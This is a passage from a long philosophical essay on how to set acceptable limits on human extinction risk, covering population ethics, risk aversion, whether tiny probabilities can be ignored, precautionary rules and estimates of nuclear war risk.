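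Another way to avoid this conclusion would be to use the future only as a tie-breaker between options that are equally good for people today. Ng thought this irrational. A starving person may refuse to swap a bowl of rice for any number of trinkets, but would surely give up a minute fraction of one grain for enough of them. Similarly, anyone who cares about the future at all should accept a tiny loss today for a big enough future gain.

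If the future is finite, the paradox disappears, and valuing future lives less than present ones loosens the limit. Counting each of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives at a thousandth of a present one raises the limit in the example from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 10 million. That is still over 1,000 times stricter than the limit based only on people now alive. Someone would have to value each future life at less than a millionth of a present one to give future people as a whole no more weight than the present population.

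### Limits based on obligations

Another approach bases the acceptable risk on what people owe future generations. In *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, Tonn (2009) turned three such obligations into numerical limits on extinction risk: fairness, unfinished business and maintaining options. All the limits were at or below 10⁻²⁰, about as strict as the squared rule for industrial accidents.

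Tonn and Tonn (2025), in *Medicine, Futures, and the Prevention of Human Extinction*, describe maintaining options as leaving future generations free to explore their own paths "through time and space", which extinction would prevent. They list maintaining options alongside obligations to prevent extinction, to pass on sustainable societies and to protect the essential nature of being human, but set no numerical limit.

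Comparing expected lives lost with lives saved would not justify a limit as low as 10⁻²⁰ in Bostrom's scenario. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a risk of that size means an expected loss of 0.0001 lives, so saving one person would justify a risk 10,000 times larger. Anyone who defends 10⁻²⁰ must therefore assume either far more future lives or an obligation that ordinary benefits cannot outweigh.

Such a strict limit also appears to be lower than the natural risk of extinction. *Preventing the Next Mass Extinction* extends the framework to other species and suggests planning 1,000 years ahead. It concludes that humanity already meets the standard for its own extinction, though "by chance, not by design". That conclusion looks wrong if the standard is anywhere near 10⁻²⁰ a year. Even if only one mass extinction in 10,000 were severe enough to kill every human, the natural risk would still be roughly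 100 million times the standard, or more.

However, the obligation to prevent extinction need not become stricter as the number of possible future people grows. *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen, 2023) explores a cultural explanation of why extinction would be bad, as an alternative to the usual focus on lost future lives. If extinction would be bad because humanity would leave something unfinished, another million years of possible births wouldn't necessarily make it worse.

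#### What to do when the risk is too high

A limit is useful only if someone acts when the risk exceeds it. In *Human extinction risk and uncertainty*, Tonn and Stiefel (2014) set out six levels of action, from doing nothing (Level I) to an extreme war footing in which society organises its economies around reducing extinction risk (Level VI). They compared these levels with different patterns of lower and upper estimates of the risk over 1,000 years, from three moral perspectives: fairness, maintaining options and having no regrets.

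Using two estimates makes sense because a risk that is certainly too high calls for a different response from one that might be. But a limit of 10⁻²⁰ would be little help in choosing between those responses, because almost any credible upper estimate would exceed it, whether the danger came from asteroids or nuclear war. Society would also need to consider how far the risk exceeded the limit and what each response would cost.

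If 10¹⁶ future lives count fully, even Level VI may be too mild. Reducing extinction risk by one in a million would then be worth 10¹⁰ lives, more than the number of people now alive, so the rule would justify sacrificing the entire present generation, provided that later generations could still be born. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley raise this objection to a prominent argument for longtermism, the view that the long-run future deserves far more attention. They say the argument goes too far because it implies that we should reduce the risk even if people today must make extreme sacrifices, and that democratic governments therefore can't use it as a guide.

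This objection is strong against the rule as a complete guide to policy, but weaker against strict limits on new risks. Under such limits, a generation must not gamble with its successors' existence, but it does not have to give up nearly everything for them.

### Whether unborn people can lose anything

The most direct way to reject the low limits is to deny, as person-affecting views do, that preventing someone's birth is a loss. The sum then excludes the 10¹⁶ people who would never be born, and the limit in the example returns to 1 in 8,000.

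The non-identity problem is a difficulty for these views. Suppose a couple can have a child now who will have a fairly good life, or wait a year and have a different child whose life will be much better. Having the first child harms nobody, because that child would not otherwise exist, yet waiting seems better. Narrow person-affecting views allow the couple to have the first child, while wide views require them to wait. Thornley (2024), in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, argues that both kinds of view lead to unacceptable results in more complicated cases, and concludes that governments and individuals should probably do more to prevent extinction this century. Someone who finds it obvious that there is no duty to have children may prefer to accept those results.

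#### Would happy lives count for nothing?

Many people also believe that creating a miserable life makes the world worse but creating a happy one doesn't make it better. This belief, called the procreation asymmetry, seems to favour extinction. Some of the billions of people born in future will be miserable, and if the happiness of the others doesn't count, the total must be negative.

Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, argues that this conclusion doesn't follow, because a neutral addition can cancel out something bad. Suppose Ana has a welfare of 5 and Ben does not exist. Adding Ben at a welfare of 1 makes the world no worse. It would be better for both to have 4 than for Ana to have 5 and Ben 1, because total welfare is higher and more equally distributed. So the world with both at 4 can't be worse than the world with Ana alone,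 even though Ana has lost a unit of welfare and adding Ben was supposed to be neutral. Similar reasoning shows that adding good and bad lives together need not make the world worse.

A neutral addition can also cancel out something good. Suppose Ana's wellbeing rises from 5 to 6 and Ben is added at 1. It would be better for both to be at 5, but by the asymmetry that would be no better than Ana existing alone at 5. So Ana's gain doesn't make the world better overall when Ben is added. If Ana represents people now alive, who gain by not being killed, and Ben represents later generations, it becomes hard to show that survival is better than extinction, even when every life is worth living. This puzzle is about which outcome is better, and it doesn't make killing Ana permissible.

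#### Contractualism

Contractualism does not add up welfare. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Only individuals can object, each on their own behalf, and someone who never exists cannot object.

Contractualists can still protect future people who will exist. If one generation buries nuclear waste that will leak in 300 years, the people it injures have a complaint, and some contractualists think this holds even if a safer policy would have led to different people being born. The same applies to an extinction risk created today that may not strike until 2400, because it would kill whoever was alive then. But only the people killed could complain, so the limit on acceptable risk wouldn't be lower if extinction cut off a longer future. And if complaints can't be added together, a 1 in a million chance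 of killing everyone gives each person the same complaint as a 1 in a million chance of death that they alone face. A contractualist limit might therefore be close to HSE's limits on individual risk.

### Whether the future will be good

The calculations so far also assume that future lives are worth having. Parfit thought that our descendants might make the future very good, but Mogensen observes that this is much weaker than saying they will. Some philosophers expect the future to be bad, often because of how humans treat other animals.

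Moderate doubt about whether the future will be good changes the limit little. With a 60% chance of a good future and a 40% chance of an equally bad one, the expected value is a fifth of that of a future certain to be good, so the acceptable risk is only five times higher. The chance of a good future would have to be about 50.00005% to raise the limit a million times. If that chance fell below half, *V* would be negative and extinction would count as a gain under the rule, at least before counting the deaths of present people.

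Even pessimists who care only about reducing suffering can't assume that human extinction would end it. Mogensen notes that an engineered pandemic would be unlikely to kill animals distantly related to humans, which could go on suffering for one to two billion years, until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable.

#### Pettigrew's argument from risk aversion

Pettigrew accepts that the future is good on average but still reaches an unsettling conclusion. The argument uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's decision theory, in which a cautious person may give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify. Pettigrew considers four possible futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy life.

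| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 1 million |
| Middling | 10¹³ | nearly all the rest |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | 1 in 1,000 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 1 billion |

A donor can slightly reduce the chance of extinction by supporting a charity that works for a long, happy future. The charity may secure a long future without making it happy, so half of the probability removed from extinction goes to a happy future, a third to a middling one and a sixth to a miserable one. The donation is worthwhile in terms of expected value because it adds three times as much chance of a happy future as of a miserable one.

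But suppose the donor is a birdwatcher who would rather be sure of seeing 35 new species than take an even chance of seeing 100 or none. For someone that cautious, an increase in the chance of the miserable future counts about 1,000 times as much as an equal increase in the chance of the happy one, so the calculation favours making extinction more likely. Pettigrew adds that even bold donors should be cautious on behalf of others. If three climbers in a roped group of eight would rather turn back than risk serious injury, the leader should turn the group back, even though the other five want to go on.

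Buchak applied the same theory in a 2019 lecture and concluded that preventing extinction should take priority over improving the health of people alive today. Caution can be a reason for or against preventing extinction, depending on whether extinction is among the worst outcomes or protects against something worse.

Pettigrew's result also depends heavily on how the donation shifts the probabilities. By Pettigrew's figures, the middling future is about a million times as likely as the happy one and a billion times as likely as the miserable one. If preventing extinction raised the probabilities of all three in proportion, nearly all of the added probability would go to the middling future, and the same cautious donor would favour survival. The original split may suit a charity trying to transform the future, but a proportional split seems a better assumption for someone deciding whether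 to allow a dangerous experiment.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, also suggest that a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains the intuition about the climbers more naturally. Such a duty doesn't require adopting anyone else's attitude to risk. They don't claim that the duty exists, only that it fits common intuitions better than Pettigrew's principle does. Another of their objections is that future people's attitudes depend on what we do now. If one choice would produce a timid population and another a bold one, each population might prefer the choice that would have prevented its existence.

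Their most practical objection is that anyone who fears a miserable future can work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. However cautious one is, it is better to reduce the chance of misery by making a good future more likely than to reduce it by the same amount by making extinction more likely. They also doubt that everyone would ever agree to stop having children, so an attempt to hasten extinction would probably be violent and might make a miserable future more likely.

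Mogensen adds that extinction is a gamble too, since another species or an advanced AI might take over. In a version of Pettigrew's model with slightly different figures, extinction is the better choice even for moderately cautious people. But when Mogensen included a 20% chance of vast happiness elsewhere in the universe and a 20% chance of equally vast suffering, survival became the better choice even for extremely cautious people, because extinction no longer looks safe with so much uncertainty in the background. Mogensen calls these assumptions very crude, so they mainly show how easily the original result can change.

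### Counting only the people now alive

Most of these disagreements matter less when the benefit is small. A 1 in a million risk of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths among people now alive. Someone with a person-affecting view should reject that risk if the only benefit is a scientific curiosity or a slightly cheaper product. A contractualist could reject it too, because people who gain almost nothing have a reasonable complaint about even a small risk of being killed. Someone who thinks the good and bad in the future cancel out exactly must still weigh the same 8,000 expected deaths against the benefit.

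For someone who adds up all welfare and expects the future to be terrible, the deaths of everyone alive today aren't enough reason to reject a risk of extinction. Eight billion deaths count for little against 10¹⁶ miserable lives, just as they do against 10¹⁶ happy ones. Present deaths aren't enough for Pettigrew's cautious donor either, because for that donor a remote chance of enormous misery outweighs almost everything else. To condemn the risk, both would need a moral rule against killing that doesn't depend on total welfare.

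The deaths of people now alive may give governments enough reason to prevent catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis, even without assuming longtermism, already implies that governments should spend much more on prevention. But a risk limit based only on people now alive rises quickly if they stand to gain a great deal from taking the risk. If a technology could greatly extend their lives, the acceptable risk might be far above 1 in 8,000, as in a calculation Bostrom published in 2026.

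## Whether some probabilities are too small to count

If extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁶ lives, a one in a quadrillion chance of preventing it is worth ten lives. A donor who accepts this should prefer a charity offering that chance to one that would certainly save nine people. The same reasoning gives equally odd results for threats, because anyone could stop almost any activity with a phone call. If a caller told a city that its marathon would set off a device that kills everyone on Earth, officials who gave the story even a one in a billion chance of being true would have to count ten million expected deaths and cancel the race.

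Philosophers call this way of reasoning fanaticism. As Kosonen explains in *Tiny probabilities of great value*, a fanatic thinks that any chance of a prize, however small, is better than a guaranteed benefit, however good, if the prize is large enough.

The officials might reply that cancelling the race is just as likely to set off the device, so the two risks offset each other, as with the dropped pencil. But in *In Defence of Moderation*, Barrett thinks it would be suspiciously convenient if remote chances of infinite value always offset each other exactly, and the same doubt applies here. It would be simpler to treat every probability below some cut-off as zero.

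### Buffon's cut-off and its modern successors

In 1777, the French naturalist Buffon proposed a cut-off of 1 in 10,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, he noticed that a healthy man of 56 doesn't worry about dying within the next 24 hours, although mortality tables put the odds against it at only 10,189 to 1. Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010), in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*, explain that Buffon called this level of confidence "moral certainty", which falls short of proof but is good enough to act on.

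Buffon wanted to solve a puzzle about a gamble called the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. The expected winnings are infinite, because each possible number of tosses adds $1 to the total. A player who followed expected value would pay any price to play, despite a 50% chance of winning only $2. If the player ignores very unlikely runs of tails, the game is worth only a modest sum.

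An obvious weakness in Buffon's reasoning is that people may be wrong to ignore a risk. He also considered the risk over only one day. At the same daily risk, the man would have a 3.5% chance of dying within a year and a 30% chance of dying within ten. He can sensibly ignore the risk of dying today, but the risk over these longer periods is large enough that he should write a will.

Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) defends a modern version of the cut-off. Monton argues that always maximising expected value will, in some cases, very probably leave people needlessly poor and close to death, so they should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake.

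The philosopher Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that no real decision requires infinite precision. People already ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, and Smith thinks this rule must have some tolerance, so they may also ignore outcomes with a probability close enough to zero. He lets the threshold differ from one decision to the next because it would make little sense to ignore half a million separate one-in-a-million events.

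The condition makes Smith's principle easier to accept but less useful for setting a limit on extinction risk. If a decision has a finite number of possible outcomes, someone can satisfy the principle without ignoring any of them, by setting the threshold below the probability of the least likely one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that Smith allows people to ignore small probabilities but doesn't require it, so a player could still pay a fortune for the St. Petersburg game. Neither point supports a fixed threshold such as 1 in 10,000.

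### Dividing a risk until it disappears

An annual extinction risk of 1 in 20,000 is half of Buffon's cut-off. A society that applied the cut-off would ignore this risk every year, yet the risk would add up to a 39% chance of extinction over 10,000 years.

A much larger risk can also fall below the cut-off if it is stated over a shorter period. *Pascal's mugging*, an Effective Altruism Forum article on tiny chances and huge stakes, points out that an existential risk of 1 in 100 per century is the same as a risk of about 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. If the cut-off lies between those figures, whether to ignore the risk depends only on which period someone chooses.

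People can also divide a risk by its causes. A 1% chance of extinction might consist of 1,000 different scenarios, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Ignoring each scenario as too improbable would mean ignoring the whole 1%. Even a certain outcome can be divided into tiny probabilities. A shuffled deck of cards is bound to end up in some order, but each particular order has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷.

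A sharp cut-off has strange effects on risks close to it. Suppose a government must accept either a 1 in 9,999 chance of killing one person or a 1 in 10,001 chance of killing all eight billion. Under Buffon's cut-off of 1 in 10,000, only the first chance counts, so the government should risk everyone's life to protect one person. The philosopher Martin Peterson suggested making the limit vague, so that some risks are clearly negligible, others clearly are not, and the rest are borderline. That removes the sharp cut-off, but a government could still treat a clearly negligible chance of extinction as less important than a slightly larger chance of one death.

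Cut-offs based on expected deaths, like Kent's, avoid this problem. For example, a limit of 0.001 expected deaths would allow at most about a 1 in 8 trillion chance of killing eight billion people. But the marathon caller's threat would easily exceed the limit, because the claimed harm is so large. A yearly risk could still fall below the limit if someone assessed it minute by minute.

#### Parfit's nuclear engineer

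Parfit (1981) accepted that it may be irrational to think about a one in a million chance of accidentally killing one person. But he thought most people don't believe a nuclear engineer would be irrational to think about the same chance of killing a million people. Ignoring the first risk seems reasonable because little is at stake, not because one in a million is too small to matter.

Parfit used the example again in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, where he argued that people shouldn't ignore small chances when the stakes are very high or when they take the risk many times. If 100 reactors each had 1,000 parts with a one in a million chance each of causing a catastrophe on any given day, people would run that risk 100,000 times a day and could expect a catastrophe about every ten days.

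A recurring extinction risk meets both of Parfit's conditions, so his argument is a strong reason not to apply Buffon's cut-off to it. Taken literally, though, the point about high stakes also means that the city must listen to the caller. The two cases seem to differ in their evidence. The engineer's figure is based on knowledge of how parts fail, while the officials say one in a billion only because they can't rule a story out. That is a reason to distrust the officials' number, but not to ignore a well-supported number of the same size.

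### The case against negligible risks

In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue that a theory of how people should choose should not include a threshold for negligible risk. They first argue that any sensible threshold must depend on the context, because the same individual risk means more expected deaths in a larger population. A 1 in 10,000 lifetime risk of death might seem negligible to a community of 100 people, who would expect 0.01 deaths. But even a lifetime risk of 10⁻¹², Peterson's example of a truly negligible risk, would mean 100 million expected deaths in a population of 10²⁰.

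This leads to a dilemma about which context to use. Suppose a chemical has a one in a million chance of killing each person exposed to it. A town of 1,000 people might reasonably ignore it, since the chance that anyone there will die is about 1 in 1,000. But if 10,000 such towns all ignore it, somebody will almost certainly die, which isn't a negligible risk. A regulator could instead consider the whole population over time, but would then have to predict which other chemicals people will introduce and how all the risks will add up. A threshold was appealing partly because it would save regulators this work.

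Extinction changes this dilemma slightly. A single event would kill people in every town, so the danger wouldn't look smaller if each town considered it separately. But governments can still make it look smaller by considering each year or technology separately.

Lundgren and Stefánsson also object to treating small risks as exactly zero. Suppose two playground paints are identical except that one could cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. Someone who ignores the risk must call the paints equally good, although the safer one is plainly better. The same would be true of two reactor designs if the only difference were that one had a 1 in 20,000 chance of ending humanity.

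A defender could use ignored risks to break ties, which gives the right answer about the paints. But if the safer paint cost one cent more, there would be no tie, and the defender would have to choose the riskier paint to save a cent. Ng's objection to using the future only as a tie-breaker applies here too.

### Attempts to repair the cut-off

#### Fixing the period

The simplest fix is to choose one period and always use it. This prevents people from switching from years to minutes to make a risk look small enough to ignore, but how much danger they ignore then depends on the period chosen. If Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 applies to each day, as in his own example, a society could ignore a risk that gave humanity a life expectancy of 27 years. That life expectancy would be 10,000 years if the threshold applied to each year, and a million years if it applied to each century.

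Applying the cut-off to a longer period also only postpones the problem. Over a century, the annual risk of 1 in 20,000 comes to 0.5%, which is well above the cut-off. But an annual risk of 1 in 2 million is still below the cut-off over a century, even though it reaches 39% over a million years.

Sotala, in *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, suggests using a person's lifetime as a less arbitrary period. Someone may then ignore an event if they would expect it to happen less than once in their life, though Sotala accepts that some arbitrariness remains. The test may suit small bets that a person makes repeatedly, but it is far too lenient for fatal risks. Someone could ignore a 1% yearly chance of death over 80 years because the expected number of deaths is only 0.8, even though their chance of dying from it in that time is 55%. A cautious person could set the threshold much lower than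 one, but would need another reason for choosing that number.

#### Judging whole policies

People could instead assess a choice as part of the series it belongs to. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that when people consider a long series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse would prefer to maximise expected value every time. For a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 20,000, this means comparing long-term policies instead of asking whether this year's risk matters. Ignoring the risk every year gives a 39% chance of extinction over 10,000 years, while keeping it at half that level gives 22%.

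This repair works well when the danger stays the same and society can keep to its policy. But no government can make decisions for the next 10,000 years, and each generation may find that its own share of the danger is small. The usual reason for trusting expected value over a long series is also weaker here, because it depends on later gains making up for earlier losses, and no gains can follow an extinction.

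In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) uses a story about Satan and Pascal to show that a tiny chance of winning may remain tiny even over a very long series of gambles. Satan offers humanity a gamble every fifty years. If humanity wins, he will create an unimaginable number of happy planets, and if it loses, everyone suffers for the next fifty years. Pascal keeps accepting because the prize is so large that accepting always has the higher expected value. But even after 20 million gambles, the chance of ever winning is far below one in a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros), so humanity almost certainly suffers for a billion years.

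#### Adding up what everyone does

If 1,000 laboratories each run an experiment with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction, each can ignore its own risk under Buffon's cut-off, but together they create a risk of about 1%. The same problem affects prevention. A donor who reduces the risk by 1 in a billion may think the donation makes no difference, although a million such donors would reduce it by 1 in 1,000.

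Kosonen considers a rule under which people consider the difference they could make together. This would stop each laboratory from dismissing its own risk as too small to count, but somebody has to decide who belongs to the group. It could include the laboratories in one country, all those now operating, or all those that will ever exist. The larger the group, the less risk falls below the cut-off. If the group includes everyone at all times, applying the rule in practice means counting the total risk.

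#### Grouping similar outcomes

A more technical fix, called tail discounting, ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the two extremes. Splitting extinction into 1,000 causes then makes no difference, because equally bad outcomes stay together in the ranking. In an interview published as *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen says that tail discounting also solves the problem of the two paints, but that other people can use a series of trades to get anyone who follows it to pay for something that was available for free.

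This is a real problem, but it also affects fanatics who prefer a gamble whenever it gives better odds of every prize. In Kosonen's example, someone owns a slightly improved ticket for the St. Petersburg game. Whatever finite prize it wins, the owner will prefer a fresh ticket with infinite expected value and would pay $100 to swap. Foreseeing this, the owner pays $50 in advance to prevent the swap, though declining it would have cost nothing.

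#### Ignoring only what would be abnormal

Martin Smith (2022) proposes in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* that people may ignore a possibility only if it is abnormal enough, however improbable it is. An event is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. A lottery win is very improbable but not abnormal, because some ticket has to win. It would be abnormal for a sober friend to report seeing a bus that was never there, because something would have had to go wrong.

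Choosing a shorter period doesn't make an event more abnormal, so this approach seems to avoid the trick with minutes. However, human extinction would need a special explanation even if its probability were fairly high, so the approach might lead people to ignore risks they ought to reduce. *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (Lundgren and Stefánsson 2023) gives three arguments against the approach. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers them and suggests some modifications.

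### Whether extinction would fall below the line

Even people who accept a cut-off need not ignore extinction. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) concludes that discounting small probabilities does not undermine longtermism and rejects, among others, the argument that existential risks are too improbable to matter. The total existential risk that Bostrom described as typical, 10–20% this century, is at least 1,000 times Buffon's cut-off. Even if extinction made up only a hundredth of that total, its probability would still exceed the cut-off.

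Another argument is that the chance of a very large future population is itself too small to count. Leaving out the most extreme futures would lower the expected number of future lives, but a moderately long future could still contain many times today's population. The hardest argument to answer is that one person's chance of preventing extinction may be too small to count, even if the risk itself is large. Kosonen's rule about joint action would answer this only for people who accept the rule.

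Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, adds that it is hard to find a view that undermines mainstream efforts to protect the long-term future without also undermining seat belts, voting or safer reactors. The seat-belt study's figure for a fatal accident, 1 in 3.5 million per trip, is 350 times lower than Buffon's cut-off. But Kokotajlo thinks it would be naive to put preventing extinction above everything else if the chance of success were only one in a quadrillion. The seat-belt comparison supports trying to remove a risk of 1 in 1,000, but not the donor's choice at the start of this section.

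Another way to resist that choice is to limit how good or bad any outcome can be. Mogensen notes that the standard axioms of decision theory require such a limit when extended to gambles with infinitely many outcomes. But as the total value of the universe approaches the limit, each extra life counts for less, so the importance of human survival would depend, oddly, on how many happy or miserable beings live on distant planets. A very high limit would also leave the donor's choice unchanged.

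No general theory has escaped these difficulties. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that everyone has to accept one of three unattractive views, and they extend the problem to losses. A series of gambles might start with a certain loss of one life, followed by a 99.9% chance of losing ten, then a slightly smaller chance of losing 100, and so on. Each gamble seems worse than the one before, yet the series ends with a tiny chance of an enormous loss. People must either accept that the last gamble is worse than the certain loss of one life, or hold that at some step a slightly smaller chance of losing ten times as many lives is no worse, or deny that the last gamble must be worse than the first if each is worse than the one before.

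### A separate rule for ruin

Taleb and his co-authors reach almost the opposite conclusion from Buffon, though they reserve the precautionary principle for systemic and irreversible ruin. In *Risky Business*, Read and Burnham explain the reasoning with the example of someone who jumps off a two-storey building. One jump may not be fatal, but anyone who keeps jumping will eventually die. They call ruin a statistical certainty if people keep repeating the action that risks it.

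This is a good argument against ignoring a constant risk just because each exposure is small. It works less well for one-off risks, or for risks that fall quickly enough over time, because the total can then stay well below 100%. The argument also shows that people must stop taking the risk at some point, but it doesn't rule out running a limited risk, as someone does by jumping once and then taking the stairs.

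The rule also needs a way to recognise possible ruin. Read and Burnham require a "sane possibility" of catastrophe, which would presumably exclude the marathon caller. But they think genetically modified crops meet this test, citing the possible collapse of ecosystems, and many scientists would disagree. Defenders of precaution can demand more evidence before the rule applies, or set a minimum probability, but a minimum probability brings back the cut-off and the problem of dividing risks.

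Tomasik (2005), in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, criticises the popular version of the precautionary principle, under which people assume the worst about anything uncertain. Suppose paper mills bleach with chlorine, which produces highly toxic dioxins, and someone invents an equally cheap bleach that nobody has studied. The new bleach is probably safer, but a mill that assumed the worst would have no reason to switch. Tomasik would compare the expected harm of acting with that of not acting, and notes that this comparison can still justify great caution about unprecedented technologies.

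The bleach example isn't a problem for Taleb's rule, because the harm is local. But the same objection applies to the rule when every option carries some risk of ruin. A system for deflecting asteroids might protect humanity, but someone might also use it to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. If the rule forbids any risk of extinction, it forbids both building the system and not building it. Peterson argued in 2006 that the precautionary principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice and so can't serve as a decision rule. Boyer-Kassem disputes this in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017).

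Under a more workable version, people would choose whichever option has the lowest total probability of extinction. This rule always permits at least one option, but it leads to the extreme caution that Ng rejected. People would also have to decide how many years to include. Suppose building the asteroid system carries a one-off extinction risk of 1 in a million and would remove a natural risk of 1 in 30 million a year. Building it would reduce the total risk only over periods longer than 30 years.

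## How far ahead to count the risk

A president who counts the risk over only the next four years would refuse to build the asteroid system, and one who counts it over the next century would approve it, even if they agreed on every probability. This is because building the system carries a one-time risk, while the risk from asteroids recurs every year.

The philosopher Toby Ord uses this distinction between one-off and recurring risks in *The Precipice* (2020). According to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, the distinction seems to come from Bostrom's earlier book *Superintelligence*. A recurring risk grows with the time people spend exposed to it, so an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A one-off risk doesn't grow while people wait, and it may shrink if they use the time to prepare. Fitch, who interviewed Ord about the book, suggested dealing with recurring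 risks as quickly as possible and one-off risks as carefully as possible.

Those two pieces of advice conflict when the only way to end a recurring risk is to take a one-off risk. Suppose a society faces an extinction risk of 0.1% a year and could end it through a change that carries a 5% risk. Preparing for ten years would expose it to about 1% of recurring risk. Waiting would be worthwhile if the preparation cut the one-off risk to 3%, but not if it cut the risk only to 4.5%. A society that never made the change would pass a total risk of 5% after about 51 years, so someone who looks only 50 years ahead would prefer to do nothing.

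### Nuclear deterrence as a recurring risk

The atomic bomb brought both kinds of danger. The feared ignition of the atmosphere was a one-off risk, over within moments of the first test, whereas the risk of nuclear war has continued ever since. In a comparison often attributed to the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a man might walk a tightrope safely for ten minutes, but it would be unreasonable to expect him to do so for two hundred years. Two hundred years contain about 10.5 million ten-minute stretches, so even with a 1 in 10 million chance of falling in each, he would have a 65% chance of falling at some point.

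In *Common sense and nuclear warfare*, Russell also compared the nuclear powers to two youths who drive straight at each other until one swerves and the other shouts "Chicken!". The youths risk only their own lives, while the statesmen also risk the lives of hundreds of millions of other people. Perkins (2014) argues in *Accidental Nuclear War and Russell's "Early Warning"* that even a few countries with a few hundred weapons would almost certainly have a nuclear disaster eventually. That follows if the yearly risk stays above some fixed level above zero, but not if countries keep reducing it fast enough.

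The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman tried to estimate the yearly risk of nuclear war by splitting the path to it into steps. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) explains that he considered only crises involving Cuba and identified three events that could have started one, which gave a rate of 6% a year. He put the chance that such an event would lead to a major crisis at 33%, and the chance that a major crisis would lead someone to use a nuclear weapon at 10–50%. Multiplying these gives a 0.2–1% yearly risk that a nuclear weapon is used. Hellman put the risk of full-scale war at 0.02–0.5% a year, which matches these steps if the first use has a 10–50% chance of escalating that far.

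In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman later preferred a rougher method that covers every route to war. A risk of 10% a year seems too high to him, because the world would then have had less than a 1 in 500 chance of getting through sixty years without a nuclear war. A risk of 0.1% seems too low, because present policies could then continue for about 1,000 years before war became likely. At the past rate of one major crisis in 66 years, that period would include about fifteen crises like the Cuban crisis of 1962. He therefore puts the risk at about 1% a year, with a range from roughly 0.3% to 3%. A child born today who lives to 85 would have a 25% chance of seeing a nuclear war at the bottom of the range, 57% at 1% a year and 92% at the top.

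The lower end of this range depends on how dangerous the 1962 crisis was. If Kennedy was right to put the odds between one in three and even, one such crisis every 66 years gives a risk of 0.5–0.8% a year. But his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the odds at one in 100, which gives only 0.015%. Bundy's figure may be too low, because American officials didn't know at the time that the Soviet submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. American destroyers were forcing those submarines to the surface, and a crew member reported decades later that one captain had ordered his torpedo armed before another officer talked him down. A rate based on a single crisis is very uncertain, so 1% a year is a plausible figure rather than a measured one.

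#### From nuclear war to extinction

A nuclear war would not necessarily cause extinction. Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, expected a full-scale war to kill over a billion people, which could leave several billion alive. Multiplying his yearly risk of war by the chance that a war would kill everyone gives the yearly extinction risk. If that chance is one in a thousand, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues supposed for illustration, a 1% yearly risk of war means an extinction risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, or 0.1% over a century. If it is one in ten, the extinction risk is 0.1% a year, or 9.5% over a century.

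The two risks also accumulate differently, because survivors of a first war could get rid of their remaining weapons. But a 1% yearly chance of a billion deaths means 10 million expected deaths a year, so the risk of war would be far too high even if extinction were impossible.

Hellman's own limits for nuclear war vary widely. In the chapter on risk assessment, he calls 1 in 100 million a year acceptable because it is comparable to the risk of an extinction-level asteroid. In *Acceptable nuclear risks*, a Federation of American Scientists page, he applied a criterion from a 1957 weapons-safety report and got about 1 in 200,000 a year, a limit 500 times looser. He has also suggested lowering the limit over time, because a yearly risk that might be acceptable for a decade could be unacceptable for a century. This seems sensible for a danger that nobody can remove at once, provided the limit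 does fall.

### What people alive today can control

Hellman's totals cover a lifetime or a century, but Bostrom's claim that a 10⁻⁸ cut in existential risk would be worth 100 million lives depends on a future of a billion years. Thorstad (2023) objects in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that a seemingly tiny change in total risk can require a huge change in the risk for each period.

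Suppose humanity is to have a chance of just 10⁻⁸ of lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries. If the risk per century is a constant *r*, then

(1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10⁻⁸

Taking logarithms gives *r* ≈ 18.4 ÷ 10,000,000, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. (The working paper prints 1.6 × 10⁻⁶.) This is about 1 in 540,000 per century. Many people who worry about existential risk put the risk at 15–20% for this century, which is about 100,000 times higher. So even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years would require the risk per century to fall that far and stay there for ten million centuries.

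Thorstad also objects that present people have little control over most of those centuries. They may be able to make this century and perhaps the next few safer, but they probably can't do much about the risk a million centuries from now. Later generations would have to keep the risk down, even though each would bear the full burden of its own restraint and only a tiny part of the loss from extinction. A few reckless generations could also undo the work of many careful ones. If the risk in one century is one in ten, about 100,000 centuries would need to have no risk at all to bring the average down to one in a million.

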